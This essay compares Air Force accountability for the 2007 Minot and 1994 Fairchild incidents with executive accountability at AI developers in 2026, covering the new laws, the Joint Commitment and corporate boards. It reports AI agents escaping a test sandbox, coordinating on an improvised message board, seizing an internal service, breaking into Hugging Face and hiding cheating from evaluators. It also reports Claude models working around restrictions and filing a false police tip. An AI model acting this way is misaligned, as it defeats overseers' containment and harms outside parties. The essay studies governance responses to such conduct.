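No general lost a command over the flight. Wings normally report to a numbered air force, which reports to a major command. The Air Force had given its numbered air forces very small staffs, an arrangement called skip-echelon, and in practice the bomb wings dealt directly with Air Combat Command. Elder told Battema that he handled awards, decorations and performance reports, and had "no command authority". The Pentagon's inspector general noted that the order setting up the missile flights went to the two wings for action and to Elder's headquarters only for information.

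Battema objected to this excuse because the Air Force instruction behind skip-echelon was about staffing and did not take away anyone's command. He also pointed out that the instruction applied to groups, yet the Air Force relieved two group commanders. He still concluded that the Air Force was probably right about Elder. That is the better reading of the facts, because Lundell and Westhauser ran units that made the mistakes and Elder did not.

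The fault was in the command structure. The three-star general between the nuclear bombers and their major command had no day-to-day responsibility for operations, training or maintenance. When an organisation takes authority away from a post, it also loses someone who could have answered for the result. The Air Force later returned those duties to the Eighth Air Force.

General Ronald Keys is harder to excuse. He had led Air Combat Command for more than two years, his command had ordered the missile flights, and the wings reported to it. Battema found no public record of any censure. Keys had announced his retirement in June 2007, two months before the flight, which may explain why nobody relieved him. But retirement did not rule out a letter of admonishment. Moseley received one after he had retired, over an unrelated matter.

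The way the Air Force set up its inquiry probably also helped Keys. He appointed Raaberg, his own command's director of operations, who examined leadership only up to the wing level. The inspector general sent two people to oversee the work, but an inquiry with that scope was unlikely to reach Keys, who had ordered it. Warner later asked Welch in writing whether culpability stopped at the wing commanders. Welch replied, without naming anyone, that neglect of the nuclear enterprise had been widespread.

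The case of Emig's successor, Colonel Joel Westa, is a clearer example of leadership responsibility because the Air Force followed the four conditions much more closely. Westa took over the wing in November 2007 and had almost two years to improve it. The wing then did badly in several nuclear inspections, and a newly formed bomb squadron was "not ready" for its nuclear mission. In October 2009 the commander of the Eighth Air Force relieved him for loss of confidence, without waiting for an accident. Eighth Air Force's announcement, *Minot bomb wing commander relieved of duty*, ruled out any "alleged misconduct or wrongdoing". The failures were in Westa's area, and he had the authority, warning and time to fix them.

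### The Fairchild crash

On 24 June 1994 a B-52 crashed at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington state while practicing for an air show, killing all four people on board. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur Holland, was notorious for dangerous flying. Battema counted seven well-documented unsafe episodes in about three years, any of which was reason to ground him. In that time he served under four wing commanders, three operations group commanders and five squadron commanders.

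In March 1994 Holland nearly flew a B-52 into a ridge. His squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, asked Colonel William Pellerin, who commanded the operations group, to ground Holland. Pellerin gave Holland a verbal reprimand, left no record of it and let him keep flying. McGeehan decided that he would not let his crews fly with Holland unless he was aboard himself, and he died in the crash.

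The Air Force court-martialled Pellerin, who pleaded guilty to two counts of dereliction of duty. The wing commander, Colonel William Brooks, testified under a grant of immunity. Brooks had told Holland not to bank more than 45 degrees during the display, although the aircraft's technical limit was 30. A week before the crash, Brooks watched part of a rehearsal and thought that Holland was flying too low and banking too hard. Brooks had the authority to stop Holland, had seen a warning himself and had been in command for about ten months. The four conditions give no reason to treat him more leniently than Pellerin, and Battema could not establish why only Pellerin stood trial.

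Brooks received a letter of reprimand and lost both his next wing command and a promotion to brigadier general that the Senate had already confirmed, although a local newspaper columnist wrote that he had escaped entirely. His immunity only stopped prosecutors from using his testimony against him at a court-martial, so his superiors could still take administrative action.

According to Battema, none of Holland's earlier commanders was disciplined for failing to intervene. Responsibility fell on the people who happened to hold the posts when the aircraft crashed. The widow of one of the dead said that Brooks's predecessor, Brigadier General James Richards, had congratulated Holland on the same manoeuvres at the previous year's show. Richards told investigators that he had never seen Holland act unprofessionally.

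### Is the practice ad hoc?

Battema wrote that the Air Force holds senior officers accountable in a "seemingly ad hoc" way, but he thought the service got these decisions right much of the time. It published so little about them, in his view, that outsiders suspected inconsistency or a cover-up. He recommended releasing each officer's rank and position, the action taken, the reason for it, and why the action went no higher. He opposed a written rule on accountability because commanders need discretion.

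Secrecy explains some of the confusion. Battema had to rely on court testimony to confirm what had happened to Brooks. In a later case at Minot, Air Force Global Strike Command's *8th Air Force commander relieves two commanders at Minot* mentioned lost confidence and high nuclear standards but not what the commanders had failed to do, and outsiders cannot test a decision like that against any conditions.

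Even the number of commanders relieved over the 2007 flight varies from one account to another:

- Four is the firmest figure. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Newton announced the relief of the three colonels and said that Minot's munitions squadron commander had already gone. Schwartz counted the same four posts in 2008.
- Six comes from Battema's list, which adds the commanders of a bomb squadron and a maintenance squadron. His own totals elsewhere in the paper are five and seven.
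- Seven is the figure that the Air Force's generals gave the Senate, but they were counting "leaders" removed from their positions, which can include supervisors who command no unit.

These figures are compatible if the Air Force relieved six commanders and one other supervisor. Newton mentioned four further actions, which he did not describe, against people ranked lieutenant colonel or below, and these may include the extra three. Larger numbers count the people who faced action under the UCMJ (13) and those whose certification for nuclear work the Air Force temporarily withdrew (about 90).

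Disclosure would not have solved everything, but it might have shown whether there was a good reason for keeping Wheeler and relieving Emig. A senior defence official told Battema anonymously that firing a general is usually meant to protect people higher up. That is one person's opinion, but the treatment of Keys does little to refute it.

### Luck and the terms of a post

Many people think a sanction is fair only if the person could have avoided it. Emig's case is troubling on that view, because he would probably have kept his command, with the same undisciplined munitions squadron under him, if a single member of his staff had done one of the skipped checks properly. Philosophers call it moral luck when people who behave alike are judged differently because events turned out differently. Holland's earlier commanders had much the same warnings as Brooks and Pellerin, but he did not crash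 while they were in command.

The usual defense of relieving commanders without proof of fault is that nobody has a right to a command. An officer who accepts one gains authority, status and a better chance of promotion, and in return agrees that a superior may take the command away. On this view, relieving an officer withdraws trust rather than imposing a punishment, so it needs no proof of fault. Similarly, a football club can dismiss its manager after a bad season without showing that the manager was negligent.

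This reply is a good one when someone loses only their post. It is weaker for a reprimand, which is an accusation of a failing and can lower the grade at which the officer retires. A superior who issues a reprimand ought to be able to show the failing.

The reply also depends on officers knowing the terms they accept. Battema found that Air Force courses taught very little about officer accountability. When he asked colleagues what it meant to lose confidence in a commander, they gave educated guesses. And officers who accept strict terms have not agreed to have them applied unevenly. Emig may have understood that he would have to leave if his wing mishandled a warhead, but that does not explain why Wheeler could stay.

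The Navy has a clearer rule for some accidents. Naval officers told Battema that a captain whose ship runs aground or hits another ship in peacetime can expect to lose command on returning to port, almost regardless of the explanation. This is harsh on a blameless captain, but captains know the rule in advance and can expect the same treatment as their peers.

### Rickover's principle

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and ran it for over three decades, wanted to settle who was responsible before anything went wrong. In a 1982 speech called *Doing a Job*, he argued that if people can't identify the individual responsible for a failure, nobody was ever really responsible. He disliked dividing a programme into parts and leaving no one in charge of the whole. Warner quoted another line from the speech to Welch in 2008: "The man in charge must concern himself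 with details."

Donald, who held Rickover's old job, recommended a similar arrangement for the Air Force, with a single authority over all its nuclear weapons that answered only to the service's secretary and chief of staff. At Minot, by contrast, the junior officer who kept the accounts for the warheads told Raaberg that he was the only person formally answerable for them. Raaberg proposed that the squadron and wing commanders take formal custody too, and that each outgoing commander sign the weapons over to the next, so a new commander would at least know what he was accepting and from what date.

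Naming one person is fair only if that person has authority and stays long enough to answer for the results. Someone with the title but no authority would be in Elder's position without Elder's excuse. Someone who leaves after two years can pass the problem to a successor, as Emig's predecessors did. Rickover complained that the Defense Department moved officers on before the results of their work became clear, which let each of them blame their predecessor. The director of his old programme now serves an eight-year term.

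## When an AI developer's safety oversight fails without breaking a law

An oversight failure is a leader's failure to find or correct a safety weakness in an area they supervised. At an AI developer, such a failure can break no law in a narrow or a wide sense. In the narrow sense, neither the company nor anyone who works there has broken a law. In the wide sense, the executive in charge has not broken a law, but the company may have. The narrow category is small, and it shrank in 2026 as new AI laws took effect. Those laws bind companies and not the people who run them, so the wide category is large.

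The wide category matters more for sanctions on leaders. A regulator can fine a company for a bad safety decision, but the executive who made it keeps the same job, pay and authority unless someone with power over the post changes them.

### What the law covers in December 2026

Three statutes deal specifically with AI developers. Negligence, the civil law of carelessness, applies to them as it does to everyone else.

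| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Does it reach executives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
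| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for the most powerful models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| Negligence | Long-standing | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Compensation for the harm | Yes, for careless acts they directed or took part in |

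SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will test for and control severe risks from their models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them.

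Under the incident rules, an executive could run a careless testing programme for years without anything reportable happening. A critical safety incident usually involves a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The one kind of incident that requires no victim occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

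SB 53 also sets no standard for how good a company's oversight has to be. A company that publishes a modest framework and follows it has complied, even if most experts think the framework is poor. For any company above the $500 million threshold, the top fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, so nothing an AI developer did in 2026 can violate it. The EU AI Act goes further than either state law because it requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models, as well as describe how they do so. But it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is often when poor oversight inside a laboratory occurs.

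Negligence is the only one of the four that applies to individuals. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. Executives are not liable merely because of their post. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and there is no claim if a careless decision harms nobody. The Air Force's 2008 letters did not depend on such harm.

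In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms that the state attributes to ChatGPT. In the complaint, the state seeks to hold Altman personally liable for conduct that it describes as reckless and wilful. Two of the counts are for negligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Florida will probably have to tie particular decisions to Altman himself, which is much harder than showing that he ran the company.

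### A company's own framework

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to publish documents explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, as Nordot reported.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

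A big advantage of judging AI executives by their company's framework is that, unlike the officers Battema questioned, they can hardly claim to be unsure of a standard the company wrote and published itself. The disadvantage is that the company can also rewrite the framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

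There are three ways in which breaking a published framework can become unlawful:

- Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty. A breach that would only have been embarrassing in 2025 can therefore be illegal in 2026.
- Consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive business practices. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving the public, whether or not any AI law applies.
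- A company may have promised a regulator to do certain things. In 2025 OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as part of a corporate restructuring. It included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of POLITICO's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

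Under all three routes, accountability falls mainly on the company. It may be fined if an executive's team ignores the framework, but it may face no fine if the executive supervises badly without breaching a vague framework.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a set of safety promises called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also signed it and compared it to a constitution (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

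Duball called it a four-point plan. In outline, the companies undertook to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended
- give the relevant oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking, or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- have independent auditors assess whether the models work as their designers meant them to
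- have an independent committee at board level review internal progress reports on the controls.

The board committee is the part most relevant to holding executives responsible. Directors often know only what executives choose to tell them about safety problems. Regular reports to a committee would create a record of what each side knew and when, and an executive who left out a known weakness would find the omission hard to explain later. The reported terms have the committee review reports, but none requires it to investigate an incident, identify who was responsible or recommend a sanction.

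The commitment carries no penalty, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), he also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but how they would do this is unclear. A company that exposed a rival's poor controls might gain commercially, but it would also give the rival a reason to do the same to it.

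In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the commitment a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing these systems unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

It could still acquire some legal force by accident, because a signatory that falsely told the public it had these controls could be sued by a regulator for deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the obvious federal agency to bring such a case. Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

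### OpenAI's decisions, 26 May to 29 July 2026

The Joint Commitment followed a serious failure at one of its signatories. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, which can take long series of actions by themselves, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

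OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The table follows that report and keeps to what staff learned and decided.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online where it was not allowed to | Did not shut the work down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
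| 5–6 July | A second alert followed an outage; responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
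| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unexpected model behaviour | Investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation entirely and informed the public |
| 23 July | – | Reported that all work with the family of models was shut down |
| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
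| 29 July | Staff found one more version still running | Shut it down |

The break-in took place from 10 to 13 July, about six weeks after the first sign and three days after the restart. The inaction in May has the clearest link to what followed, because a team had seen agents online where they shouldn't have been. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from that observation to the final shutdown and describes the whole period as a series of operational failures.

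The restart on 7 July is harder to judge. In its favour, staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported one to the software's maker, and the agents then exploited a different weakness that nobody had known of. But responders had found a takeover of an internal service only two days before the restart. A cautious manager would have wanted to know what the agents had been doing with that access before restarting them.

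OpenAI's explanation, given in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the July response. But according to the technical report, the responders on 27 June had already connected the alert to an improvised message board. So two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the board before the July leaders made their decision, and the information did not reach those leaders in a form they understood.

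This partly excuses the July leaders and is a serious complaint against whoever designed the reporting lines. The missile units at Hill that never received a report on the Minot flight had much the same excuse. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team knew, but an executive's responsibility depends on whether any executive did.

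### What executives had heard

The best evidence about executives comes from The New York Times, which reported on 29 September, the day of the White House meeting, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary of the report, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

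If that account is right, some executives resemble the four generals whom the Air Force faulted for doing too little about known problems, which is a more serious charge than failing to notice a problem. But the emails could look different in context. Executives at every technology company ask for faster work, and such a request is damning only if the executive had heard that speed would mean skipping checks.

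OpenAI made a milder admission in the technical report, writing that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The headline on Constantin's article went further, since an earlier response might not have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly than OpenAI had that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

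The mention of hindsight is fair for some of the signals, since nobody in May could have predicted this particular attack. But it took no hindsight to see that an agent had gone online without permission, and the internal team saw it at the time. OpenAI's statement comes close to conceding a failure under Gates's "should have known" standard, although it attributes the failure to signals rather than to any person.

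Outside reviewers have not filled the gap. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the agents' attack and the day of the restart, but not the responses to the signs in May, June and early July, from which outsiders could learn most about management. METR also acknowledged that it had not assessed how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated, as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out. Raaberg's inquiry into the Minot flight was similarly limited.

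OpenAI identifies the people involved only by function, as an internal team, on-call staff, and the leaders responsible for incident response. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Until it discloses who supervised the testing environment and what that person heard, outsiders can establish that the company received warnings but not that any particular executive received them.

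### California's suit and the other inquiries

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The defendants are two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Bonta blames a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, which does not identify an executive who could be dismissed.

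Bonta relies on two old and broad areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of the community. Both claims make the narrow category hard to define in advance, because a judge could rule a decision unfair years after an executive had confirmed that it complied with every AI statute.

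The main question is whether the attack was foreseeable. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of events, including previously unknown software weaknesses. On the public evidence, Bonta has the stronger argument. In negligence law, at least, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. In May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and it was fairly obvious that agents being tested on their hacking ability might attack systems there.

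The sorting below is provisional, since no court has ruled.

| Decision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models with some safeguards off | Allegedly unlawful | Bonta says OpenAI lacked proper oversight; OpenAI says the tests need this to measure real abilities |
| Letting work continue after the signs of May and June | Allegedly unlawful | Bonta says OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped |
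| Restarting on 7 July | Disputed | Bonta says OpenAI pressed on despite evidence of weak protection; OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew of |
| Executives' calls for faster testing | Lawful in themselves | No statute sets a minimum time for testing, though the emails could be evidence of carelessness |
| Telling Hugging Face and the public on 20–21 July | Lawful | Prompt disclosure once OpenAI had made the link |
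| Shutting models down in stages until 29 July | Probably lawful | Critics call it slow, but the main accusations concern what came before |
| Public assurances about safety | Allegedly unlawful | Bonta calls them deceptive; OpenAI says it has been transparent |

OpenAI's behaviour after the incident is also in dispute. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says that OpenAI then refused to detail all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be true, but it is a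 poor defence of a particular decision. Air Force generals received disciplinary letters even though the decline in nuclear standards was also widespread.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. None of these remedies would remove an executive. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count the violations differently and reach a far larger sum, and the order to change practices could cost more than any penalty.

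Nguyen and colleagues list several other bodies looking into the incident: a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and individual attorneys general in Alabama, Montana and Florida. The coalition says OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

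Duball reports that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute, and that the claimants' lawyers argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. The main offences in that statute apply only when someone knowingly accesses a computer without permission. An employee who had personally broken into Hugging Face would plainly have committed one. No human at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in, so the claimants will have to persuade the court that the company had the necessary knowledge.

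The AI statutes may matter less. Constantin noted that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally. Under SB 53, the best argument for a reportable incident is that the models deceived OpenAI. The technical report describes models trying to hide their cheating from the evaluators, but California would also have to show that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It might have a stronger case that OpenAI broke its own framework. That case would depend on the framework's wording, since a promise to put safeguards in place before release hardly applies to a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

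So OpenAI's case probably falls outside the narrow category, though only a court can confirm that. It still falls within the wide one. If Bonta wins everything he has asked for, the organisations will pay and change their practices, but that won't settle which leaders should answer for what happened in May, June and July.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic's case fits the narrow category more closely. On 9 October 2026 the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

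In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's managers do not appear to have broken any law over the police tip. Giving false information to the police is generally a crime only if the person knows it is false, and no person at Anthropic is known to have sent or approved the tip. A negligence claim would need a victim with a real loss, and the tip misled nobody for long. A false tip that a spam filter caught also does not look like a critical safety incident under SB 53. The disclosures cover other actions that could raise different legal questions, particularly any that involved accessing a system without permission, but on the known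 facts the poor oversight behind the police tip was probably lawful.

An executive might have to answer for the two months. OpenAI announced its own incident on 21 July, so for most of that period Anthropic's leaders had a public warning that agents in tests could do things on the internet that nobody had asked for. They also understood the risk in general terms, since Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus, quoted by Duball, that autonomous abilities "could increase the potential for harm". In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the actions itself and cut off internet access for every internal evaluation, including those that had caused no trouble. A superior applying the Air Force's approach of 2008 could reasonably have written the responsible executive a letter and left that person in the job.

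## Who can impose a sanction: the chain of command and the company board

A letter of reprimand has to come from a superior. At an AI developer, the chief executive can immediately rebuke, demote or dismiss the executive who runs safety testing. The chief executive answers only to a board of directors, which meets a few times a year and relies on the chief executive for much of what it knows.

### Above the generals in 2008

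Every officer Donley and Schwartz disciplined had several levels of authority above him. Donley and Schwartz reported to Gates, and Gates reported to President Bush. Gates said he had talked with Bush and with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, about removing Wynne and Moseley, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2008).

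Gates also had little trouble replacing the two men. Donley was nominated four days after the resignations. Schwartz, who had been planning to retire, was nominated for chief of staff, and Gates had a successor in mind for Schwartz's old post and someone else to fill that successor's job. The armed forces train many people for each senior job, so few generals are hard to replace. Burg and Close came closest to being hard to replace, because missile experts were scarce, and they kept their commands.

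In the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, Donley says that Gates and the relevant committees of Congress had been briefed on the actions. Congress had ways to object if it thought the letters too lenient, because it sets the service's budget and the Senate confirms its generals.

The table compares that arrangement with a typical AI developer.

| Question | Air Force general in 2008 | Chief executive of an AI developer |
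|---|---|---|
| Who is above the leader? | A line of superiors ending in an elected president | A board, and whoever elects the board |
| Who can remove the leader? | Any of several superiors | A majority of the board, unless the leader controls the votes that elect it |
| Who investigates? | Someone the defense secretary picks, if need be from another service | The company, or an outsider on terms the company accepts |
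| Who hears the result? | The defense secretary and Congress, with a summary for the public | The board; outsiders hear what the company publishes or a subpoena extracts |
| What can the leader take elsewhere? | Personal skills | Skills, colleagues, investors' goodwill and perhaps a rival's job offer |
| Can subordinates resist? | Hardly, since disobeying a lawful order is a crime | Yes, because they can all resign |

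Formally, a board has as much freedom as Gates had. Directors of a Delaware company can normally dismiss its chief executive by a simple vote, without alleging an offence or giving a reason. Whether they can keep the chief executive from returning depends on the factors in the last two rows and on who elects the directors.

### Five developers

| Developer | Who can remove the person in charge | Main obstacle |
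|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which a nonprofit can replace | Nearly the same people sit on both boards, Altman among them |
| Anthropic | The board; a trust can elect a majority of it | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
| Google DeepMind | The chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet | Few, if that person wants to act |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg chairs it and holds a majority of shareholder votes |
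| xAI | SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026 | Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls a majority of its votes |

Meta's directors could vote to remove Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them, and the new directors could reinstate him. Any sanction against him therefore needs his consent, and the same is true of Musk. Google DeepMind's head is much more like a general, with a full-time superior who can write a letter of reprimand or appoint someone else. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes, but neither is its chief executive. DeepMind's head is probably the easiest of the five leaders to sanction, though the superior who would do it also wants new models quickly and may have asked for the speed that caused the problem.

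At Anthropic, the outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. In principle, the trustees could elect directors willing to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for poor safety oversight alone. They have never publicly opposed him, so nobody knows how such a dispute would go.

OpenAI's arrangement is the most elaborate, because it began as a charity. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares called Class N. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch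 from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. On safety questions, the company's directors must ignore what shareholders would earn and consider only the mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by critics of the restructuring. But the published terms concern models and processes and do not mention disciplining an executive, so the committee would have to persuade one of the two boards to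 do that.

It would be awkward for the Foundation to overrule the company's directors, because most of its own directors are among them. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

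Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are part-time and that the committee has no known staff of its own. The group could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. If nobody had, the directors with the clearest duty to question executives did not know in May and June that there were failures to ask about.

### State attorneys general and Congress

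OpenAI's history as a charity also gives two state attorneys general an unusual interest in how it is run. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Under Bonta's agreement, OpenAI's senior people must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control. His office can hire experts to review those changes at the Foundation's expense.

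These are rights to information and consultation. Neither attorney general can dismiss an executive or order the board to do so, and a dispute over the California agreement goes to a San Francisco court. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving its restructuring. In the military, by contrast, a general who answered the defense secretary only under subpoena would soon be removed from command.

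OpenAI may soon have public shareholders to consider as well. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a share offering in June, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's rights will survive the offering.

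Congress had to ask OpenAI for the kind of information that the Air Force had volunteered in 2008. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in, with answers due by 1 October. He also called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A senator can embarrass an executive at a hearing but has no say over who runs the company.

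### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board has removed its chief executive once. On 17 November 2023 it announced that it was removing Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Four of its six members voted for the removal: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They alleged no crime, and the next day OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices.

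In military terms this was a relief for loss of confidence, and the directors had the right to order it. The dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned on the Friday. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft was offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

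Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, three of the four directors who had imposed the sanction, lost their board seats over it.

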